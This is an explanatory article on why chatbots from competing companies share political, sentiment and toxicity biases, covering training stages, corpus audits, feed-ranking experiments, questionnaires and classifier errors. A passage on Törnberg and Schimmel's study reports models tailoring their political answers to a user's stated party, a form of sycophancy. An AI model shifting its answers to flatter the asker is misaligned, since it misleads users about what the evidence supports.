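# Why language models from different providers share political, sentiment and toxicity biases

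## How a language model is trained and where a bias can enter

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a text. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on such models. The companies compete and publish little about how they build their models, yet the models share some biases, meaning consistent tilts in what they write or choose. Most lean left of centre on political questions. *Polarization by Default* (Pagan, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) found that models from all three companies favour polarising posts, and often negative ones, when asked to pick posts for a social media feed.

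A language model is trained in several stages, each with its own data, and researchers disagree about which stage causes the biases that models from different providers share.

### From web text to a base model

A language model starts as billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, with random values. In the first stage of training, pretraining, the developer runs a huge amount of text, called the pretraining corpus, through the model. At every point in the text, the model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. If the corpus contains the sentence "The government should raise the minimum wage," the model might give "raise" a probability of 0.05 after "The government should". The training procedure computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of that probability, which is about 3.0 here. If the probability had been 0.5, the penalty would have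 been about 0.7. The procedure then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. Pretraining repeats this for trillions of tokens.

The simplest way for a political lean to enter a model is through the balance of opinions in its training corpus. If the corpus has many more sentences in favour of raising the minimum wage than against, continuations in favour become more probable, even though nobody tells the model what the minimum wage should be. But the model also learns from context, so it may continue a trade union's leaflet one way and an employers' newsletter another. Because the corpus contains many viewpoints, the assistant that a company later makes from the model need not share the corpus's overall lean.

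Developers write almost none of this text, but they decide what to include. For example, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists the data used at each stage of training the OLMo 3 models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplies 76.1% of the roughly 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens. Academic PDFs supply 13.6%, computer code 6.9%, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together 0.04%. The team started with 252.6 billion web documents and removed spam, non-English pages and duplicates, leaving 9.7 billion. It then used one small classifier to sort the pages by topic and another to grade their quality, dropped the worst pages and repeated the best up to seven times.

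The quality classifier learned from examples what good text looks like. Ettinger and colleagues' examples included plain-language explanations from Reddit and two collections of chatbot conversations. A page that reads like a chatbot's answer is therefore more likely to enter the corpus, perhaps several times. If pages on one side of politics read more like this, the filter tilts the corpus towards that side without anyone intending it. The team chose the mix of topics by training many tiny models on different mixes and comparing their scores on test tasks. This strongly favoured pages about science and software, and it also determined how much political text entered the corpus.

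Many developers now end next-token training with a stage called midtraining, which uses selected, higher-quality text. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes it as a critical intermediate stage. OLMo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, just over a quarter of them from web pages. Most of the rest was synthetic text, such as maths problems, code, and questions with answers, that other models wrote or rewrote. About 6% of the tokens were instructions with responses, and about 8% were step-by-step reasoning, some of it from Google's Gemini and Alibaba's QwQ.

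After this and a short further stage that trains it to handle long documents, the model is a base model. Researchers are interested in base models because a bias already present in one cannot come from fine-tuning, the training that follows. But a base model's training data can include more than ordinary web text. OLMo 3's base model, for example, was also trained on a good deal of output from other companies' chatbots.

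### From base model to assistant

A base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", which a base model may follow with three more questions or with something like a newspaper comment. Fine-tuning, also called post-training, quickly turns the base model into an assistant. Base training of the 32-billion-weight OLMo 3 model took about 47 days, and fine-tuning took about 9.

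Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. The model still predicts the next token, but the text now consists of requests paired with example answers, and the penalty applies to the answers. The developer chooses the requests and decides who writes the answers. The model learns to answer questions about immigration the way the examples do, whether they present both sides or mostly side with migrants.

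The writers may be people the developer hires, but they are often other models. OLMo 3's conversational version learned from about 2.15 million requests, including some 302,000 from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with ChatGPT. Ettinger and colleagues replaced answers from the older GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. About 110,000 further requests concern safety and teach the model, among other things, which requests to decline, so a bias against toxic text could obviously enter here.

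The next stage, preference optimisation, uses pairs of answers to the same request, one "chosen" and one "rejected", to make answers like the chosen ones more likely. One method uses a reward model, a second model that gives each answer to a request a single numerical score. The developer trains it to score chosen answers higher than rejected ones, as human raters would. The assistant then generates its own answers, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the assistant's weights to raise their scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

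The other common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), needs no reward model. It minimises −log σ(β(*a* − *b*)), where *a* is the logarithm of the factor by which the chosen answer's probability has changed since the stage began, *b* is the same for the rejected answer, β is a constant that the developer sets, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. This quantity shrinks as the chosen answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one.

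With either method, a bias can enter through whoever chooses between the answers. Raters who find one political slant more reasonable, or a gloomy tone more serious, will pass that preference on to the model even if the developer's instructions never mention it. Preferences can also come from language models. For many of OLMo 3's pairs, one of Alibaba's large Qwen models wrote the chosen answer and a much smaller one wrote the rejected answer, without a judge, while GPT-4.1 judged other pairs. A final round of reinforcement learning mostly rewards correct maths, working code and following precise instructions, but here too a language model scores general conversation.

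### How researchers put a number on a bias

A text's stance is whether it supports, opposes or is neutral on a policy. A model has a political lean if its stances fall consistently on one side of the left-right axis. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) tested each model on 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, such as one on free childcare. They put each statement in 72 wordings and repeated each wording 30 times. The repetition is necessary because a model may agree with a statement in one wording and reject it in another. They then averaged the answers for each policy area into a score between −1 (always opposed) and 1 (always in favour).

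When a model selects texts instead of writing them, researchers compare its selection with the pool it chose from. Directional bias is the average of a feature among the selected texts minus its average in the whole pool. If posts in a pool have a mean polarisation score of 0.45 and the selected posts have a mean of 0.60, the directional bias is +0.15. For a category such as left-leaning authors, directional bias is the category's share of the selection minus its share of the pool.

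Pagan and colleagues measure the other features with standard tools. A model fine-tuned on tweets gives each post a polarisation score from 0 to 1, meant to capture how divisive it is. The score may partly reflect subject matter, because the Bluesky and Reddit samples, which averaged about 0.8 against 0.45 for X, also contained far more posts about news and social issues. Sentiment comes from VADER, a rule-based program that rates wording from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive). Toxicity comes from Detoxify, a classifier that rates abusive language from 0 to 1. Sentiment and toxicity are separate measures, since a post that mourns a flood's victims is negative but not toxic.

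Automatic classifiers do nearly all of this scoring because there is too much material to read by hand, and they make mistakes. Bhatia and colleagues used GPT-4o to label stances and agreed with 92 of the 100 labels they checked. Sorting whole documents into left and right is harder. The pair of language models that Ceron and colleagues used identified 75% of right-leaning news articles but only 59% of left-leaning ones, often labelling the rest neutral. On a smaller set of documents from a training corpus, the figures were 89% and 81%. Their counts therefore probably understate left-leaning text. The errors could have other causes, but they are consistent with the models treating somewhat left-leaning text as neutral, which is a general risk of using language models to measure the biases of language models.

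### Why a shared bias is harder to explain than a single one

Suppose that models from three providers over-select left-leaning authors by 6, 9 and 12 percentage points. The shared component of the bias is the average, 9 points, and the provider-specific components are the differences from it, which are −3, 0 and +3 points. This split depends on which providers are in the sample. If all of them are American, a component that looks universal might be specific to American companies.

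The bias that all companies' models share and the bias specific to one company's models need different explanations. One company's rating guidelines can explain why its models differ from the rest, but they cannot alone explain what all the models share. Attributing the shared bias to fine-tuning therefore also requires explaining why separate companies' fine-tuning converges. A common training corpus can explain why models resemble one another, but not why they differ. An experiment in which fine-tuning shifts a model's lean shows that fine-tuning has a large enough effect to matter, but does not establish that it is the reason Claude and Gemini agree.

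Three explanations of the shared component are in play:

- Providers pretrain on much the same web text, and the tilt is already in it; Ceron and colleagues, who audited several corpora, found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in all of them.
- Each provider's own fine-tuning creates the bias, and the companies end up in similar places because they want similar things from an assistant.
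- The providers' fine-tuning has ingredients in common, such as public datasets and answers written by one another's models.

These explanations can all be true in part, and the first and third become harder to tell apart once chatbot output gets into pretraining data, as it did with OLMo 3. Pagan and colleagues lean towards the first because the biases point the same way across providers. But their experiment varied the provider, platform and prompt, not the training data, and shared ingredients in fine-tuning would produce the same agreement.

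### What commercial providers keep closed

To find directly where a bias enters, researchers would need to inspect the data that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google trained on and test their models before and after fine-tuning, but outsiders can do neither. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI developers' openness each year, gave them an average of 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. Training data was among the subjects they disclosed least about.

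European law requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and enforcement began in August 2026. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, grades these summaries. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found that most providers name well-known datasets such as Common Crawl without saying which version they used, and that none lists the websites it crawled. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is typical in naming Common Crawl, and AIAL's *Claude Opus 5* assessment notes that it describes no other individual dataset. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* ranking gives that summary a C for transparency, the one for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a C+, and Apertus, a Swiss model with open data, an A. The summaries support one premise of the web-text explanation, that competing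 companies draw on a common source, but they don't show how similar the text still was after each company had filtered it.

Base models are also often unavailable. The leading commercial providers offer only the finished assistant, and even a company that lets anyone download a model's weights may hold back the base version, as Alibaba did with Qwen 3 32B. Most experiments therefore use the few fully open models, whose developers publish the training data as well as the weights. Ceron and colleagues wanted models whose training corpora did not overlap and chose Pythia, Falcon 2 and OLMo 3, though only OLMo 3 came with the data for every training stage. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how fine-tuning changes models' answers, used OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus because their developers had released a copy of the model after each stage.

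The versions of these models that researchers use are small, mostly between 7 and 12 billion weights. Ceron and colleagues note that smaller open models have tended to show more mixed and less consistent political leanings than the large commercial ones, so the shared political bias is weakest in the models that are easiest to study. Ettinger and colleagues put the computing bill for their 32-billion-weight model at about $2.75 million, so anyone who wants to change the corpus and train again from scratch will usually have to use a much smaller model.

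## The tendencies that models from different providers share

The evidence that commercial models share biases comes from giving them the same task and comparing their responses. Some researchers have models choose among posts that people wrote. Many more ask models political questions or have them write about politics.

### Choosing posts for a feed

Pagan and colleagues sampled 5,000 posts each from X, Bluesky and Reddit. In each trial, they showed a model 100 of these posts, drawn at random, and asked for its top 10. They ran 100 trials for every combination of three models (OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash), three platforms and six prompts. Across the 54 combinations, this gave 5,400 trials, in which the models chose 54,000 posts out of 540,000, counting repeats.

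The models saw the text of each post but not the author names or like counts. The six prompts differed only in their opening instruction. The "neutral" one was just "Rank these posts". The others asked for posts that would interest a general audience, go viral, generate engagement, inform people or provoke debate. The table gives each model's directional bias, averaged over the three platforms. The values in the first three columns are also averaged over the prompts.

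| Model | Polarisation | Sentiment | Toxicity | Toxicity, "engaging" prompt | Toxicity, "informative" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +0.127 | −0.028 | −0.014 | +0.138 | −0.103 |
| GPT-4o mini | +0.134 | −0.030 | +0.002 | +0.028 | −0.055 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +0.134 | −0.056 | +0.017 | +0.120 | −0.101 |

The polarisation bias is almost the same across providers. It averages 0.132, and every provider is within 0.005 of that. The prompt affected the bias far more than the provider did. The bias was +0.231 under the prompt for debate and +0.208 under the neutral prompt, but on X it was close to zero (−0.002) under the prompt for posts of general interest. Although the providers' averages are similar, GPT-4o mini's bias varied about half as much from prompt to prompt as the other two models' did.

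The sentiment bias is smaller and less uniform. All three models chose slightly more negative posts on average, Gemini most of all, but under the informative and general-interest prompts they chose slightly more positive ones. (This says nothing about attitudes to particular politicians.)

All three models picked posts that were more toxic than the pool average when asked for engagement and less toxic than average when asked for information, so averaged over prompts they share hardly any toxicity bias. The shared pattern may not be a bias in the usual sense. If toxic posts do attract more replies, a model that picks them under the engagement prompt is making a correct forecast, and the three models could agree because they all learned the same fact about social media.

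The political result covers only X. Right-leaning authors made up 43.4% of that pool and left-leaning authors 17.9%, and the leaning of most of the rest was unknown. Among the chosen posts, the left-leaning share was on average 9.0 percentage points higher than in the pool, and the right-leaning share was 4.2 points lower. All three models over-selected left-leaning authors, and Claude under-selected right-leaning authors more than the other two did. Pagan and colleagues write that the recommendations invert the platform's political composition, but adding the average biases to the pool shares still leaves more right-leaning authors (about 39%) than left-leaning ones (about 27%) among the chosen posts.

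To compare features that have different scales, Pagan and colleagues convert each bias to R², roughly the share of a feature's variation associated with the difference between chosen posts and the pool. For numerical features, they calculate R² = *d*²/(*d*² + 4), where Cohen's *d* is the difference between the two means divided by the standard deviation. Polarisation has the largest average R², at 0.055. This gives *d*² = 4 × 0.055/(1 − 0.055) ≈ 0.233, or a *d* of about 0.48, which is a moderate effect. The chosen posts are therefore roughly half a standard deviation more polarising than the pool. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average chosen post would score higher than about 68% of the pool. The same conversion gives a *d* of about 0.26 for toxicity, counting shifts in both directions.

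### A preference for division or a preference for news

The polarisation result may simply reflect the posts' topics. The same classifier supplied both the polarisation scores and the topic labels, and the two measures are suspiciously close. The table compares the polarisation scores with the proportion of posts labelled "news and social concern". The last column gives the average across the six prompts.

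| Platform | Mean polarisation in pool | Proportion of news in pool | Rise in polarisation among chosen posts | Rise in proportion of news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.45 | 0.446 | +0.199 | +0.185 |
| Bluesky | 0.80 | 0.775 | +0.095 | +0.100 |
| Reddit | 0.82 | 0.823 | +0.103 | +0.114 |

The polarisation and news columns nearly match, as they would exactly if every news post scored 1 for polarisation and every other post scored 0. They also move together from prompt to prompt. On X, the prompt asking for debate raised the polarisation score by 0.412 and the proportion of news by 0.418, while the general-interest prompt barely changed either. Individual scores vary less than they would if each were either 0 or 1, so the classifier probably measures something besides topic. Still, most of the apparent preference for polarising posts could be a preference for news over posts about sport and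 people's daily lives.

Pagan and colleagues also trained a statistical model to predict which posts the language models would choose, and polarisation contributed more to its predictions than topic did. This doesn't establish that polarisation influenced the choices more than topic, because when two features carry nearly the same information, such an analysis splits their contributions somewhat arbitrarily. A better test would compare the chosen and unchosen posts within news alone.

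A preference for news would be easier to explain than a preference for division. The versions of the prompt opened differently, but all asked for a ranking "from most to least relevant", so even the neutral one gave the models an objective. Three companies' models may rank a post about an election above one about someone's breakfast simply because most people would consider it more relevant.

Topic could explain part of the political result too. The over-selection of left-leaning authors was largest under the two prompts that favoured news most, at 16.7 points for the debate prompt and 14.4 for the neutral one. It disappeared under the prompt asking for viral posts, which favoured news least. A preference for news would produce this pattern if the left-leaning authors in this sample posted more news. But it would not explain why right-leaning authors still lost 10.5 points under the general-interest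 prompt, where the proportion of news fell slightly.

The political labels are also not very reliable. Two small language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral, inferred each author's politics from a profile and some posts, and a label counted only if both models agreed. There were only 279 authors. If the reported pool shares count authors, the left-leaning group has about 50 people, and a few prolific ones could change the result considerably.

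The models received only the first 200 characters of each post, which probably matters little on X but cuts off most of a long Reddit post. Their outputs have less room to differ on short, headline-like fragments, so the cutoff may have made the models look more alike than they would on full posts.

The experiment did not vary the training data, so it cannot test the shared-data explanation. It also included only one model per company, so the differences between companies could equally be due to the models' size or age.

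### What political questionnaires measure

Most of the evidence that chatbots lean left comes from questionnaires written for people. The most popular, the Political Compass Test, has 62 statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents agree or disagree, with no neutral option, and the test places them on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. In *The Hidden Bias*, Löhr, Yuan and Färber (2025) gave the test's statements to eight models from Google, OpenAI, Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek. All eight scored between −0.57 and −0.92 on an economic scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right), and all were on the libertarian side of the social axis.

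Other questionnaires give similar results. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) used the 38 statements of the Wahl-O-Mat, a German voting-advice website, and found that every open model tested agreed more with left-leaning parties than with right-leaning ones. Larger models leaned further left. Models with 7 or 8 billion weights sat 9% of the way from the centre of the German parliament to its left end, and the largest sat 22% of the way. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots with political quizzes and reported that all but Elon Musk's Grok had changed little as politics in Washington shifted.

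*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) showed that models' scores on the Political Compass test depend heavily on how the questions are asked. When ten models were given the test's statements without being forced to choose an option, all of them often failed to choose one, and three of the four GPT models never did. Most researchers therefore force a choice, but the scores then shift with minor changes in wording. Asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion, instead of asking how it "perceives" the statements, moved it from −1.5 to −3.2 on the economic axis and from −1.9 to −4.4 on the social one. The largest differences between wordings were greater than the difference between Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's scores on the same test.

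Röttger and colleagues then asked two of the models to write short opinion pieces about the statements. GPT-3.5 changed position on 19 of the 62 statements and Mistral 7B on 23. On economic statements, about two thirds of the changes were towards the right. Every change was from agreeing to disagreeing, which suggests that the multiple-choice format itself makes models more likely to choose "agree". If the format affects all models this way, it will make their answers look alike whatever they have learned about politics.

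Yet both models stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant under all ten wordings that Röttger and colleagues tried in the multiple-choice test. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly defends the test by citing evidence that the direction of the lean holds across questionnaires. Changing the language can also shift the results only slightly. In Löhr and colleagues' data, switching from English to French moved Gemini 2.0 Flash about 0.24 to the right economically, but it remained well left of centre.

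Models that usually answer more like Democrats can answer more like Republicans when the asker claims to be a conservative Republican. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models survey questions that the Pew Research Center had put to Americans. On the 500 questions that divide the parties most, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' 70–77% of the time. This share fell to 14–43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican and rose to 85–93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

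Törnberg and Schimmel argue that models respond to an unidentified asker as if that person wants a left-leaning answer. When they asked the models which answer the person was hoping for, the models chose the Democrats' preferred option 75% of the time. When asked to describe the person, the models nearly always described a researcher, pollster or academic. The models also gave much the same answers to an asker who claimed to be an academic as to an unidentified one, which is consistent with this argument.

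Some of their other evidence is weaker than it looks. They found that conservative cues moved the models about eight times as far as progressive ones, but a score that starts at 75% has much more room to fall than to rise. They also found that the models leaning furthest left by default moved furthest right. But they measured each model's shift from its default score, which would create some correlation automatically, and they tested only six models. A model that has its own left-leaning default and tends to agree with whoever states a view could produce much the same results.

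Even if Törnberg and Schimmel are right, it isn't obvious why the models they studied, which came from five companies, would all infer the same kind of asker and adapt to that person's views. The models could have learned from web text who usually asks survey questions, and fine-tuning that rewards agreeable answers could have trained them to agree with that person.

### Political writing without a questionnaire

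If questionnaires alone produced the lean, it should disappear when models do tasks that people actually use them for. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) turned real users' requests for writing help into templates such as "write a blog about". It combined 1,000 of these with each of 212 political issues and ran them on eight models from four families: Meta's Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Another model then labelled the stance of each text.

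Each model had a usual stance (for, against or neutral) on at least 70% of the issues, although the requests didn't ask for a particular one. GPT-4o mini, for example, was consistently neutral on the ethics of abortion but consistently favoured gender-inclusive language and cutting carbon emissions.

These habits were very similar across families. Röttger and colleagues compared each pair of models using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two models have identical mixes of stances and 1 when the mixes have nothing in common. The least similar pair scored 0.02 averaged over all issues, roughly the value for two models that support a policy in 50% and 67% of their texts. The models are therefore close but not identical, and the average includes some two dozen issues, such as domestic violence and fascism, on which nobody would expect them to differ. The two largest disagreements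 both concerned Chinese politics, where Alibaba's model was more favourable or more neutral than the rest, so where a company is based seems to matter at least on those topics.

The models leaned in the same direction here as well. Röttger and colleagues compared them with Democratic and Republican voters on 20 of the issues, using answers that volunteers gave to policy questions on a website. The models were closer to the Democrats on 17. On a scale from −1 (everyone opposed) to 1 (everyone in favour), they were on average about 0.3 from Democrats and 0.8 from Republicans. On some issues the models fell outside the range between the two parties. Democrats were almost evenly split on the death penalty, at −0.04, while the largest model from each family scored around −0.5. Twenty issues may not represent American politics as a whole. But these requests look nothing like an academic survey,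 so the models guessing that a researcher is asking can't easily explain the result.

The same approach gave a different result in Sweden. Before the 2026 election, a team led by Chalmers University of Technology had six current models write just over 148,000 texts on 107 Swedish political issues. *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2026) reports that the models generally landed near the middle of the Swedish party system and favoured no single party. GPT stood out for writing mostly neutral texts, while Grok deviated strongly on migration, crime and gender. Most companies' models again clustered together, but around what Swedes would call the centre. This does not contradict the American results, because the Swedish centre accepts policies that are left-wing in the United States, such as publicly funded healthcare for everyone.

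### The Washington Post's test and the argument over what counts as left

In mid-2026 the Washington Post put 30 political questions to six chatbots and recorded whether each answer gave only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones or both. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers. The figure was 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 40% for Grok 4.3, though Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model. It was 50% even for Arya, a chatbot that the right-wing platform Gab built on what it calls conservative principles. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93% of its answers and only left-leaning arguments in 7%.

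These figures depend heavily on the instructions. The Post told the models to write at most 30 words, at a ninth-grade reading level, which leaves little room for a second point of view. A critic of the test reran it on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and got similar results with the Post's instructions. Removing the word limit cut GPT-5.5's share of left-only answers to 62%, and removing all the instructions cut it to 34%. For Claude, the shares were 17% and 9%.

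The critic also objected to the questions. One was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources, and the Post counted "yes" as the right-leaning answer, although many Republicans would say no. Another was whether the government should decide what colleges teach or "academic freedom" should prevail, wording that makes one side sound better. The critic therefore kept only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans the right-leaning one. On those questions, with no special instructions, GPT-5.5 gave left-only answers 16% of the time and Claude never did.

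This seriously weakens the Post's numbers, but it doesn't show that the models are neutral. A chatbot could present both sides every time and still always side with the left. To check for this, the critic had two newer models score the same answers for overall lean. They placed 67% of GPT-5.5's answers left of centre, mostly by a little, against 16% of Claude's. GPT-5.5 therefore still shows a moderate left lean, and Claude a much smaller one. Because language models did the scoring, these figures may understate the lean if mildly left-leaning text was scored as neutral.

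Part of the disagreement is about what an unbiased answer would be. The Decoder notes that GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek argued against the death penalty although most Americans have long supported it, which makes public opinion the standard. But it also objects that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus, and by that standard a model that sides with the evidence isn't biased, even if its answers favor one party. Röttger and colleagues suggest in *IssueBench* that models may support same-sex marriage because their developers trained them to encourage fairness and kindness, without intending to favor a party. In the University of Michigan School of Information's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?*, Ceren Budak, who studies digital platforms there, argues that companies' choices can also introduce biases outside party politics.

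The measured bias that models share depends on which score researchers treat as fair. If they decide that a fair score on some test is −0.2 instead of 0, every model's measured bias shifts by the same amount, which changes the shared component but not the gaps between providers. Explaining why chatbots in general lean left therefore requires choosing a neutral point, but explaining why GPT-5.5 leans further left than Claude does not.

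### Grok and ordinary use

Grok is the most common exception to the shared lean, though not a consistent one. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) reviews earlier tests, some of which place Grok with the left-leaning majority, while in another it was the only right-leaning model of eight. The Post and Chalmers results are also mixed. Grok stood out in both, but it still gave more left-only than right-only answers in the Post's test.

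A company can evidently release a model that departs from the usual pattern. The sharpest contrast comes from a test before the 2026 American midterm elections, in which the research studio Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok named the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT named the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report.

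However, the percentages do not measure how strongly either model leans, because a model with a slight but consistent preference for one party will pick that party nearly every time it has to choose. The models also searched the web, and Grok's results often included conservative voter guides, so some of the difference may come from what they found. OpenAI objected that Convovo had used its developer interface and that ChatGPT users would see something different.

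A study of real accounts partly supports this. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 Americans asked their own ChatGPT accounts the same election questions in the days before the vote. Two of the 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a candidate outright. In preliminary results, answers shifted towards the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations when ChatGPT could use its memory of earlier conversations. That shift is far smaller than the one Törnberg and Schimmel found when the asker named a party.

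## The case that web training corpora are the source

The simplest explanation for why competing companies' models share a political lean is that the companies trained them on much the same text. According to this argument, more of the political text on the web leans left than right, and a model picks up that lean by learning to predict the text. Companies that share no staff, code or guidelines therefore end up with models that lean the same way.

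Löhr and colleagues found that their eight models differed little, which suggests to them that all eight are "drawing from a similar, politically-tilted informational well". This explanation requires no coordination between companies. It covers DeepSeek, whose developers in China had no obvious reason to want a chatbot with the views of Western progressives. It also applies to tasks the developers probably never planned for, such as the feed ranking that Pagan and colleagues studied.

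### How much text the providers have in common

Good evidence suggests that providers use a common source. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, report that over 80% of the training text for both OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's Llama was derived from Common Crawl. The public collections that smaller developers use also overlap. According to the review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), three popular ones (the Pile, RedPajama and Nemotron-CC) all sample Common Crawl and add books, academic papers and code. The review also describes C4, a filtered version of Common Crawl, as skewed towards Wikipedia, patents and American news.

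The providers' corpora are not identical, though, and they may be becoming less similar. Since 2023, many websites have used a file called robots.txt to tell AI companies' crawlers not to access their pages. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that, among the million most visited sites, 10.6% fully block OpenAI's training crawler, 9.1% Anthropic's and 9.5% Common Crawl's. Some newspapers with licensing deals, including the Wall Street Journal and Le Monde, allow OpenAI's crawlers and block the others.

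News sites block crawlers more often than most sites do, and the rate varies with their political leaning. In a sample of 3,668 rated outlets, 58.0% of neutral outlets blocked OpenAI's crawler, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning and 4.1% of right-leaning outlets. Right-leaning news has therefore become the easiest to collect. If the political balance of the web determines models' political lean, this should slowly push new models to the right, other things being equal.

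### Counting political documents

Ceron and colleagues have done the most to measure whether the common source is skewed. The September 2026 version of their paper covers six datasets. Four are from OLMo 3: the pretraining corpus (Dolma 3), the midtraining corpus (Dolmino 3), the supervised fine-tuning data, and the preference optimisation data. The other two are RefinedWeb (the main web corpus for Falcon 2) and the Pile (the training corpus for Pythia).

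Such corpora are too large to label in full, so the team drew random samples. For OLMo 2, the model in an earlier version of the paper, they took about 300,000 documents from 22.4 terabytes of pretraining text. They used reservoir sampling, which keeps the first *N* documents and then gives each later document, the *i*-th, a probability of *N*/*i* of replacing a randomly chosen kept document. Every document has the same chance of selection, and the method works without storing the corpus or knowing its length in advance. The team excluded code and non-English text.

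Two language models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Google's Gemma 4, then labelled each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. A document counted as leaning even if only one model labelled it that way. If the models gave opposite leans, Gemma's label decided the result. The neutral label included recipes and maths problems as well as political texts that take no side.

Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all six datasets, by ratios from 1.66 to 6.28. In the sample of OLMo 2's pretraining data, 12,790 documents leaned left and 4,644 leaned right, a ratio of about 2.75.

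| OLMo 2 dataset | Documents labelled | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Share with a lean | Left-leaning per right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 299,915 | 12,790 | 4,644 | 5.8% | 2.8 |
| Midtraining | 200,000 | 10,537 | 3,374 | 7.0% | 3.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 193,447 | 2,863 | 242 | 1.6% | 11.8 |
| Preference optimisation | 313,609 | 5,792 | 920 | 2.1% | 6.3 |

Supporters of the web-text explanation can cite the column showing the share of text with a political lean. Political text was three to four times as common before fine-tuning as during it, and the pretraining corpus was about 16,000 times the size of the supervised fine-tuning data. Nearly all the political text a model is trained on therefore comes before fine-tuning.

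The last column is evidence that fine-tuning contributes to the bias. The fine-tuning data contained little political text, but that text leaned left much more heavily than the text in the other columns. Fine-tuning also comes last and trains the model directly on how to answer people, so a few thousand examples could have a disproportionate effect.

### How far the counts depend on the classifier

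The earlier version of the paper gave a considerably higher range of ratios, from 2.3 to 12. Comparing the two versions doesn't show whether a better classifier finds a smaller imbalance, because the newer version changed both the classifier (previously a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta) and the OLMo data. The counts for RefinedWeb and the Pile are identical in both versions, which suggests that the new classifier was never run on them.

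Based on the error rates, the change of classifier alone could have lowered the ratios. The old classifier found 66% of both the left-leaning and the right-leaning articles in a test set of news, so its misses did not favour either side. The new pair found 59% of left-leaning articles and 75% of right-leaning ones. Considering misses alone, this difference would turn a true left-to-right ratio of 2.75 into 2.75 × 0.59/0.75 ≈ 2.2.

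The old classifier's false positives also matter, and they skewed the other way. It correctly labelled 66% of the 1,148 left-leaning articles in the test set, or about 758. Only 65% of its left labels were correct, so it must have applied that label about 1,166 times, about 400 of them wrongly. The same calculation for the right gives about 160 wrong labels. Most of these mistakes were on articles that human annotators had called neutral. Wrong left labels therefore outnumbered wrong right labels by about 2.5 to 1, uncomfortably close to the 2.75 to 1 ratio that the classifier found in the pretraining corpus.

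The false-alarm rate is probably much lower on ordinary web text than on news. When Ceron and colleagues sorted 30,000 neutral documents by topic, the largest groups were casual conversation, Python programming and arithmetic, and only 658 fell under government and elections. But neutral documents outnumbered the rest of OLMo 2's pretraining sample by 16 to 1. If the classifier mistakenly labeled just 1% of them left or right, about a sixth of all left and right labels would be wrong.

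Party names can also bias language models used as judges. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024) used language models to repeat an experiment in which people had rated political statements as positive, negative or neutral. Naming a party changed the models' ratings. The human raters had shown this bias only for extreme parties, but the models also showed it for centre-left and centre-right parties. Ceron and colleagues told their classifier to use only the text of each article, but this may not prevent the bias because political articles often name parties.

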